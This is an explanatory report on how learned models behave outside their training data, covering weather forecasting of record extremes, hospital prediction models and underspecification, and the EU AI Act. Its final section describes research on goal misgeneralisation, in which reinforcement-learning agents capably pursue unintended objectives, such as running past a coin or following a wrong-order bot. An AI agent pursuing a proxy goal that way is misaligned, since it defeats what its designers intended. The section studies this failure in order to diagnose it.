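Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each dataset, each from different random starting weights. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states per storm.

One of these storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts by the Full and Random networks showed Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The networks trained without strong cyclones all predicted that Lee would weaken at first, and their predicted pressures stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that the forecast was wrong.

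The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began before the storm reached 988 hPa, these networks followed its growth for about a day and then predicted almost no further intensification. If the forecast began after that, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the pressures in their training data. A simple ReLU network would instead continue in a straight line beyond its data. The Random networks did well with just as little data, so the amount of data cannot explain the failure.

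The networks trained without strong cyclones had still seen very low pressures in storms outside the tropics. Those storms did not help, probably because they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air and have a different relationship between pressure and wind. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. On 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the Full networks. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because a storm's location can be inferred from the inputs, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. The North Atlantic test was easier because that ocean accounted for only about 9% of the data removed in the global version, compared with 51% for the western Pacific.

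Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, a cyclone's winds approximately satisfy the gradient-wind balance,

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z the height at which the air has a given pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the speed of the wind around it and f a measure of the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward force from the pressure difference, and the right side combines the effects of the storm's rotation and the Earth's. The storms in ERA5 satisfy the equation. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts of both the Full networks and those without strong cyclones broke it about equally badly. The Full networks therefore predicted strong storms much better without being more faithful to the physics, much as the planetary transformer predicted orbits without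 computing forces. It also suggests that building this balance into a network might not be enough to let it forecast storms it has never seen.

The experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect other learned models to have the same limitation because they learn in the same way, but this is still a conjecture.

### Record rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm brought an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours to a square 100 km wide around Dubai. The maximum there in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, predicted the right time and place but less than 33 mm of rain.

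The training data contained many storms of the same kind elsewhere in the northern hemisphere that had brought as much rain or more, so this may not be extrapolation. Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms in other regions "translocation", and they distinguish regional gray swans, which are unprecedented only locally, from global ones. They traced which parts of the input influenced the forecast and fine-tuned models on altered data. The results suggested translocation, and they found no evidence of extrapolation from weaker storms. A conclusive test would require retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms, which they considered too expensive.

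Whether an event lies outside the training data therefore depends on which events the model treats as similar. A model that learns each place separately would have to extrapolate to predict Dubai's rain, while one that learns from similar storms anywhere could interpolate.

### Records of heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026; first version 2025), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared models on a much larger set of unprecedented events. For each land grid cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the most extreme values between 1979 and 2017 and collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke those records. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so these are not independent events.

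Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). Pangu-Weather did not, but all three predicted wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors than any of them at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in forecasts for the next few days.

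The learned models mostly erred towards ordinary weather. They forecast too few records. They also predicted temperatures that were too low during heat records and too high during cold records, and winds that were too weak during wind records. These errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the record, as if the forecasts for each place were softly capped near its previous extreme. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin.

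Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, dispute that forecasting too few records proves a model cannot extrapolate. A model trained on squared error, as GraphCast was, forecasts an average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates a single outcome. Suppose there is a 30% chance that tomorrow reaches 42°C and a 70% chance that it reaches 38°C. The model would forecast the average, 39.2°C, and not 42°C, even if it had these odds exactly right.

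This objection does not fully explain GraphCast's errors on record days. When the temperature does reach 42°C, the average forecast is 2.8°C too low. A single simulation drawn from the same odds gives 42°C three times in ten and 38°C otherwise, so it is also 2.8°C too low on average. Its root-mean-square error is larger, at about 3.3°C. HRES must therefore have had some further advantage over GraphCast. Wessel and colleagues report that the HRES forecast was warmer than the average of the IFS ensemble in over 80% of records, whereas a typical ensemble member would be warmer only about half the time. HRES's finer detail may be part of the reason.

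### Comparing ensembles

Newer learned models avoid the averaging problem by producing ensembles. Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2 (also known as FGN), on heat over land in 2022. They compared both with the IFS ensemble, in its raw form and with a simple statistical correction. They scored forecasts of whether a record would occur using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

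| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over raw IFS, three days ahead | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | – | 39–45% |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. During the heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London was higher than any member of the IFS ensemble predicted, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier, while the learned models still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

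The ranking depends partly on which dataset is treated as the truth. The table uses ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather, which the two learned models had trained on. These estimates contain 795,818 record cases for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. Judged against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and the IFS had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The learned models again did better, by 7% to 19%, but 50–52% of station records were still higher than every member of their ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

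This is good evidence that current learned ensembles give better warnings of record heat than the 2022 IFS ensemble did. It covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out problems with extrapolation. A local heat record is usually cooler than some temperatures elsewhere in the training data, so most of these records probably resemble Dubai's rain more than the cyclones that Sun and colleagues removed from that data.

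### Physical solvers with learned parts

A hybrid model keeps the equations that modellers trust and learns the rest. NeuralGCM, the best-known example, uses a physical solver for the large-scale motion of the air and a neural network in place of the parametrisations. The solver's equations hold in any climate, but the network was trained only on ERA5.

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) describes 34-year simulations by the model NeuralGCM with the sea surface 1, 2 and 4°C warmer than in reality. Its developers did not expect it to extrapolate, and thought its results with 4°C of warming were probably unrealistic. The warmer simulations also drifted over time, unlike those of a conventional climate model. This fits Rocha and colleagues' argument that each fitted component limits the predictions that pass through it.

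An earlier hybrid model suggests a partial remedy. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) used a neural network to replace a climate model's computationally intensive simulation of clouds and other small-scale processes. When trained only on the present climate, the network could not handle a much warmer one. After training on half a year of data from the present climate and half a year from a simulation with the sea surface 4°C warmer, it worked well in both climates and at temperatures in between. The warmer data let the network interpolate instead of extrapolate, but they came from the physical simulation, so the network also learned that simulation's assumptions about clouds in a warmer world.

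The same approach might work for storms. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent to find slight changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022) that would produce an extreme outcome in a weather model. The altered storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data. These storms are only as reliable as the model that generates them, and Sun and colleagues caution that inserting synthetic cyclones into realistic global weather could itself cause unphysical forecasts.

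### What forecasters do now

The US National Hurricane Center began using learned models in its forecasts in June 2025. According to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), a former branch chief at the centre found that Google DeepMind's ensemble gave the most accurate guidance on both track and intensity over the whole Atlantic season. The ensemble also made forecasters unusually confident, about three days ahead, that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly before it struck Jamaica. Melissa reached winds of about 185 miles per hour and a pressure of 892 hPa (WLRN, *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting*, 2026).

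That success does not contradict the removed-cyclone experiment, because other Category 5 storms had occurred before Melissa. DeepMind's researchers had also deliberately trained their model on a global database of past cyclones as well as on global weather analyses, as *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes. For storms from 2023 to 2025, the model's forecasts of track, intensity and size were on average as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day closer to the event.

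General-purpose learned models seem to need this kind of help with intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the IFS ensemble in about 90% of 41 cyclones from 2025. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Both learned models were pretrained on ERA5, in which cyclones are too weak, and then fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational estimates, which show stronger winds. The intensity of their storms still stayed close to ERA5's, so fine-tuning had not removed the bias from pretraining.

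Forecasters still use both kinds of model. When Hurricane Isaias formed in 2026, conventional models initially predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted the Florida Panhandle, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). The centre still blends several models, and its specialists make the final forecast. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the centre's operations chief warns that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. The US weather agency NOAA also runs learned global models, one of which needs 0.3% of the computing resources of its conventional counterpart. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the agency intends them to supplement its numerical models.

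### Where an average score misleads

All the networks in the removed-cyclone experiment had similar scores for global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. A weather service that chose among them by these scores could have picked one that forecasts every Category 5 storm as a Category 3. Chalumeau and colleagues cite an estimate that cyclones occupy about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's squared error were four times as large at those points as elsewhere, its global average squared error would rise by only 1.5%.

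Scoring models only on extreme events helps, but it requires enough of those events to test on. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by removing the strongest known events from the training data and testing on them, a method related to validation just outside the training window. This takes a lot of computing, because each of their 25 networks took about a week to train on four processors. It also shows only how a model behaves beyond a threshold the researchers chose, not how it behaves beyond the strongest storm on record.

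Physical models may also fail in new conditions, because modellers adjust their parametrisations to match past observations. The 2022 heat data contained 1.48 times as many records as the raw IFS ensemble's probabilities implied. The statistical correction that Wessel and colleagues had fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019 overshot, and there were only 0.72 times as many records as it implied. But a meteorologist can examine a physical model's approximations one by one because they are written down, whereas a learned model's soft cap appears nowhere in its code.

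Replacing physical models would also remove data that learned models depend on. Most still start each forecast from an analysis that a physical system produced, and they train on decades of such analyses. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, calling their results a "warning shot" against replacing the older models too quickly.

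Running both kinds of model protects against this failure only if forecasters notice when the models disagree. If a blended forecast weights each model by its past accuracy, the weights will mostly reflect ordinary storms, which learned models predict well. The blend could therefore give the most weight to the models most likely to underestimate a storm stronger than any on record.

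## Medical models that pass the same tests and differ in the next hospital

Unlike storm forecasters, doctors who act on a prediction often cannot find out whether it was right, because their treatment changes the outcome. If a model rates a patient as likely to die and the patient survives, the model may have been wrong, or the doctors may have responded well. Hospital records contain the same ambiguity because they show only what happened to patients under the care they received, not what would have happened under different care.

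### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana joined a project that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to cut costs by identifying low-risk patients who did not need to be in hospital. A neural network was highly accurate on test patients, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's account of the project, explains that the team had doubts about it because of what another model had learned from the same records. This model was less accurate but consisted of readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

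Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but they told the team the pattern was probably real. Caruana (2017) explains that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, and that hospitals treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment was so effective that their risk of death fell below that of the general population.

Some invented numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care, 10% of other patients die with ordinary care, and 20% of asthmatic patients would die if they were sent home. A model that predicts the deaths in the records will rate the asthmatic patients as half as risky as the others, so a hospital that uses it to choose whom to send home will start with them. The records can estimate

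P(death | asthma, usual care),

but the hospital needs

P(death | asthma, sent home).

Using one in place of the other assumes that the difference in care does not matter. This assumption came with the data, without anyone choosing it. The missing causal knowledge was that asthma led to better treatment, which led to fewer deaths.

The error could not show up in the accuracy score because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients. The rule held for them, so a model without it would probably have scored slightly worse. More records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern. To measure directly how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients without the usual care, doctors would have to withhold that care from some of them, which Caruana notes would be unethical.

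The readable rule exposed the problem because a doctor could compare it with what she knew about asthma. The team inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, but they could not inspect the network to check. Even if they had corrected the network for asthma, it might have contained other harmful patterns that the rule-based model had not learned.

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a model that is both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate contribution from each input:

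log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms that combine two inputs.

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at and an analyst can redraw or delete without retraining the rest. Caruana and colleagues report that this let them recognise and remove the patterns that had kept complex models out of use. They also tested the same kind of model on a different task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using data with hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of inputs. It was about as accurate as the best unreadable methods.

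Besides asthma, Caruana (2022) lists a history of chest pain, a history of heart disease and an obstructed airway as conditions that appeared to lower the risk. He also warns that sudden jumps in risk at round numbers almost always reflect human or social effects, such as a policy that applies from a certain age. He considers the unedited model correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, and thinks it needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment. So whether the assumption is wrong depends on how the model is used, which the data do not record.

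Reading a model is a limited safeguard. Deleting the asthma term gives asthmatic patients the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients, which is still too low if asthma makes untreated pneumonia worse. Other inputs correlated with asthma might also lower the predicted risk. The doctors questioned this rule because it contradicted what they knew, and they would have been less likely to question a false rule that sounded plausible.

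### When the data permit both good and bad models

Any model that fitted the pneumonia records well enough would tend to learn the asthma rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because predicting the training data well conflicts with behaving well in use. Their example is a skin cancer network that relied on ink marks doctors had made around suspicious lesions. The marks helped it predict the diagnosis, but they would be missing if doctors used the network to make the diagnosis in the first place.

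Underspecification can cause failures even without such a conflict. If models that fit the training distribution equally well behave differently on other inputs, their training error gives no basis for choosing a good one. Which model training produces then depends on an arbitrary detail, such as the random seed (the number from which a computer generates the starting weights and the order of the examples).

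D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI·S/N − I/D,

where N is the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease, β the rate of transmission and D the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 both give growth of 0.1 per day. In a population of a million, however, the number of people infected at the same time peaks at about 15,000 in the first case and 300,000 in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D from which they started.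 Separate knowledge of how long patients stay infectious would settle the matter.

### Retraining with a different seed

To look for underspecification in practical systems, D'Amour and colleagues trained each system several times, changing only a detail such as the random seed. After checking that the resulting models scored nearly the same on held-out data, they compared them on stress tests for behaviour that the held-out score does not cover. A stress test can score a model separately for different groups of patients, use data from a new source, or change an input in a way that should not matter and check whether the answer changes. If the models differ much more on a stress test than on the held-out data, the training procedure does not determine that behaviour.

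Fifty networks that differed only in their random seeds classified an average of 75.9% of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Pretraining on 300 million images made a larger network much more accurate on altered photographs. However, the accuracy of copies that differed only in their fine-tuning still varied by 1.9 points on images with reduced contrast.

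The medical experiments used systems designed for real clinics. One detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times on images from the United States and India, starting from different random weights, and tested the ten models on images from a type of camera absent from training. They measured AUC, the ranking score used in the DNA test, where guessing gives 0.5. The AUCs varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

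They also compared the calibration of two of these models, meaning how closely the predicted risks match the actual frequency of disease. The two models' calibration was almost identical on each of the four familiar cameras but differed markedly on the new one, so the same photograph could lead to different advice depending on a random number. Clinics with few specialists have the most to gain from such a system, and they may use cameras that its developers never saw.

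The evidence from a system that classifies skin conditions is weaker. Again there were ten models, and D'Amour and colleagues compared their accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Accuracy varied more within types II and IV than overall. To see whether this could be chance, they shuffled the skin types among the images and repeated the comparison:

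| Skin type | Images | Probability of variation this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and with four groups, at least one value this low would occur by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory, but it suggests that a developer who audits one trained model for fairness could reach a different conclusion after retraining it.

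### Kidney injury and the time of day

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that is common among hospital patients. A system published in 2019 predicts it up to 48 hours ahead from electronic health records, and it caught 55.8% of all episodes and 90.2% of those that led to dialysis. But these records reflect how the hospital works as well as the patient's condition, because they include the time of each blood test. Most patients have blood taken in the morning for a routine set of tests, while patients the staff are worried about have extra samples taken at other times, often for fewer tests. A model can therefore predict kidney injury partly from the staff's concern, which works only while the staff keep the same testing habits.

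D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of this system on records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They used three types of recurrent network, which reads a record step by step, and trained each type with five random seeds. On held-out data, the versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that is higher when a model catches more episodes with fewer false alarms. The researchers then made two altered copies of the test records. In the first, they shifted every patient's timeline to a different time of day. In the second, they also removed all blood tests outside a basic set of seven.

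Performance fell and the models differed more from one another, especially when both changes were made. Of two networks that differed only in their random seeds, one was far more sensitive to the changes, and the decisions that flipped were mostly for different patients or times in each network. Some of the flips would have caused a warning to be delayed or missed.

Part of the fall in performance is to be expected, because kidney function does vary during the day and the deleted tests contained some real information about the patients, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. The differences between the models are harder to explain this way, since every model lost the same information.

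In a preliminary test, a model trained without time stamps did just as well on held-out data, so the developers could have ruled out reliance on the clock without lowering the score they were measuring. D'Amour and colleagues suspect that this is common. They argue that when underspecification is the main problem, a constraint only has to select among models that are already equally good. The constraint must come from knowledge of the application, because averaging many models is not a reliable substitute. On the pixelated photographs, the average of all fifty networks did worse than the best single network.

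Linear models can be underspecified too. In the same study, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants almost always occur together, so analysts usually pick one from each cluster, and the researchers varied these picks. The models did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their accuracy varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Variants picked with the standard tool did no better than random picks on the second group.

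### Tumour slides from a new hospital

More recent work confirms that models which look identical in testing can perform differently at a new hospital, and shows that changing the random seed reveals only part of the problem. Aguilar and colleagues used the Camelyon17 dataset of lymph-node images, in part to test their theory that the feature map determines how a model extrapolates. Pathologists stain tissue with two dyes, one that colours cell nuclei blue-purple and another that colours the rest pink. Each hospital has its own staining routine, so the same tissue can look redder or paler elsewhere. The models had to decide whether an image patch 96 pixels square contained tumour.

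The researchers trained a convolutional network on 60,000 patches from three hospitals, with five different seeds, and tested it on 20,000 patches from another hospital. Its AUC fell from 0.998 at the training hospitals to an average of 0.754 at the new one, and its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 68.2%. The standard deviation between seeds grew from 0.0001 to 0.059.

They then corrected the colours with a model of how dyes absorb light. According to the Beer–Lambert law, the optical density of a stained slide, which is the negative logarithm of the share of light that passes through, is a sum over the dyes:

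optical density = (colour of dye 1) × (amount of dye 1) + (colour of dye 2) × (amount of dye 2).

Macenko normalisation estimates the two dye colours in each image and replaces them with a fixed pair of reference colours, keeping the amount of each dye unchanged. This preserves information about the tissue and removes colour differences that come mostly from the laboratory. Aguilar and colleagues took the reference colours from a single training patch and used no statistics from the new hospital. Before the correction, 29% of the new hospital's patches had an average colour within the range that covers 95% of training patches. Afterwards 95% did, so the network no longer had to extrapolate in colour.

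The average AUC at the new hospital rose to 0.984, and the spread between seeds shrank about sixtyfold. The researchers also tried three other treatments of the images:

| Treatment of the images | Accuracy, training hospitals | AUC, new hospital | Standard deviation of that AUC between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 0.754 | 0.059 |
| One fixed, random colour change for all images | 98.4% | 0.631 | 0.074 |
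| Each image's colour channels rescaled separately | 97.8% | 0.987 | 0.002 |
| Macenko normalisation | 97.6% | 0.984 | 0.001 |
| Random colour changes during training | 96.8% | 0.969 | 0.005 |

Rescaling the channels gives the red, green and blue values of every image the same average and spread. It ignores dyes and absorption, yet it worked as well as Macenko normalisation, which models them. The success of Macenko normalisation is therefore not evidence that the network needed the right physics. Both methods adapt to each image and remove its overall colour cast, and both assume that this cast is only weakly related to whether the patch contains tumour. The fixed colour change, which did not adapt to individual images, made the problem worse.

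A developer who chose a treatment by accuracy at the training hospitals would have ranked the untreated images first and the fixed colour change second, but these two did worst at the new hospital. The useful assumptions slightly reduced accuracy at the training hospitals, by 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. This qualifies the suggestion that constraints against underspecification need not reduce the held-out score. Accuracy may have fallen because colour contains a little information about tumours within a hospital, but the experiment does not test this.

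It also shows a weakness in using seeds to detect underspecification. The five untreated networks had a large average loss at the new hospital, and variation between seeds accounts for only a small part of it. Other networks with nearly the same held-out score avoided this loss, so the data did not force it. The five networks probably shared a default bias towards using colour, which changing the seed did not remove. If all five had failed equally badly, comparing them would have revealed no problem. D'Amour and colleagues anticipated this when they wrote that their method underestimates the effect, because they left many other conventional choices in the training procedure unchanged.

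The tumour test covers only one unfamiliar hospital and one fairly small network, which classifies patches of tissue rather than diagnosing patients. Another hospital might differ in its scanners or its patients, and correcting the colours would not address those differences.

### What the EU AI Act asks developers to write down

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in legally requiring some developers to record their assumptions. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include emergency patient triage and most AI that serves as a medical device. Under Article 10, developers of these systems must have practices that cover where the data came from, why any personal data were originally collected, how they prepared and labelled the data, and what they assume the data measure and represent. They must also look for gaps in the data and for biases that could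 affect health and safety. The data must reflect, as far as the intended purpose requires, the geographical and practical setting in which people will use the system.

Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include the main design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, what the system is designed to optimise, any pretrained components, the origin and characteristics of the training data, and the tests used to measure accuracy and robustness. In this report's terms, the Act requires developers to turn default biases into deliberate ones, at least where they notice them.

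These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as triage, and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

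Such a record would have had a fair chance of exposing the flaw in the pneumonia model. A developer who had to state what the deaths in the data represent should have written "deaths among patients who received the usual hospital care". The model was meant to decide who could stay at home, without that care, so comparing the statement with this purpose would have revealed the mismatch. But a developer who did not think about treatment could have written "risk of death from pneumonia" and believed it. The record also would not have mentioned asthma, which the team discovered only by reading a model.

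The differences between seeds would probably have gone unnoticed. A developer can record the seed without learning anything from it, because nobody knows in advance which behaviour it will affect. Article 10's reference to the setting might have prompted a test on new cameras or under different hospital routines, which could have shown that the model tested was unreliable. But the developer would have to train several models and compare them to discover that the training procedure itself did not determine the behaviour, and neither Article 10 nor Annex IV explicitly requires this.

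The tumour network is the easiest case. A description of its data would have listed three hospitals and their staining routines, and anyone planning to use the network in a fourth could have asked whether the stain was the same. That question would have led to a test and then a correction. But nobody could have predicted from the description how far the AUC would fall, and a developer might reasonably have written that the correction works because it follows the physics of dyes, an explanation that the channel-rescaling result contradicts.

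The hospital that buys a system may not see this record. The technical documentation is mainly for regulators and the bodies that certify products, while users receive instructions that must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations. If an assumption about staining or blood-test routines appears only in the technical documentation, the staff who could tell that it is false in their hospital will not know that the system depends on it.

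## A game agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin

In reinforcement learning, the system itself acts, whereas the medical models only made predictions and people decided what to do about them. An agent, here a neural network that controls a character in a video game, receives the current screen and chooses a move. The game sometimes returns a numerical reward, and training makes the moves that led to reward more likely. Nobody shows the agent the right moves, so the designer has to express everything they want through the reward.

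Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a correct reward may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the character starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. A program generated 100,000 different levels for training, so memorising a sequence of moves would not have worked. In all of them, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on new levels with the coin placed at random. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

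Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different objective from the one rewarded in training. This differs from a loss of skill, in which the agent gets stuck or dies on the way.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, observed both failures in a single agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It had trained alongside a bot that knew the order and had learned to follow the bot. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a bot that always took a wrong order, it followed that bot skilfully, incurring repeated penalties, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. The second kind of failure can do more harm, because an agent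 that has lost its skill usually achieves nothing.

### Why the reward could not separate the two goals

Let R be the actual reward, which the agent gets for touching the coin, and R′ an imaginary reward for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels both arrive at the same moment, so for any sequence of moves τ,

R(τ) = R′(τ).

Training changes the network only in response to the rewards it receives, so training on R′ with the same starting weights and the same levels would have produced the same network. Varying the layout and enemies taught the agent to cope with new ones, but the coin's position did not vary, so more levels of the same kind could not have helped either.

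Inductive bias therefore determined which objective the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour an objective that depends on simpler features, in line with networks' general tendency to learn simple functions, or one that gives more frequent guidance. Running right probably has both advantages, because it is useful in almost every frame, while the coin matters only at the end. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the network's inductive bias. Nobody chose this bias for the task. Even the coin's fixed position was a default, because the standard version of CoinRun, as Shah and colleagues note, always puts it at the end of the level.

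An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the training data contain evidence against it. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and in training the cheese it had to find was always in the top right corner. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, so that the corner no longer predicted its exact position. The agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

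Shah and colleagues give a similar example. Their agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points but protected it from monsters. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In games of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, so it collected fewer apples. As in the sine experiment, the data contained enough information to rule out the wrong answer, but training did not use it.

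### Yellow gems and red lines

CoinRun and the cheese maze tested whether an agent had learned to pursue an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also compared colour with shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a maze, and then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer meant "the line" or "the yellow thing", since the training reward was consistent with both.

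Colour clearly outweighed shape here, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this was not quite a preference for yellow. They noticed that the software shrinks each image before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects to correct this, simplified the mazes and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

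The way computers store colour helps explain this. The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow consists of red and green together. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green grid and earn the same reward. An agent that relies on the green grid will still detect a green line but not a red one. To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek retrained the agents on plain black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a green line and a red line. The agents split roughly evenly. Their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the colour grid explains much but not all of the behaviour. Since the random seed can determine which grid an agent uses, retraining with a different seed can change what the agent pursues.

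Later experiments found the opposite ranking. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects in four shapes and three colours, and shape generally influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. Neither ranking therefore reliably predicts what an agent will pursue. That seems to depend on how objects are drawn, what the background looks like and how colours are encoded, which few designers would think of as assumptions about the goal.

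### What each remedy asks of the designer

The simplest remedy is to move the coin during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it at random in 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and that more randomisation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it also reached coins elsewhere. As a control, they made the coin invisible to an agent trained the standard way. Its score hardly changed, so the coins it had collected before were mostly ones that happened to lie in its path.

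Both versions take little effort, but the designer must already have noticed that the coin never moves and that this might matter. Widening the range requires slightly less foresight, because the training positions need not include the ones the agent will meet later. Shah and colleagues think it is very hard to foresee every relevant kind of variation. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange someone's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic and goes on booking restaurants during it. To prevent this, its designers would have had to think of including both pandemic and normal conditions in its training.

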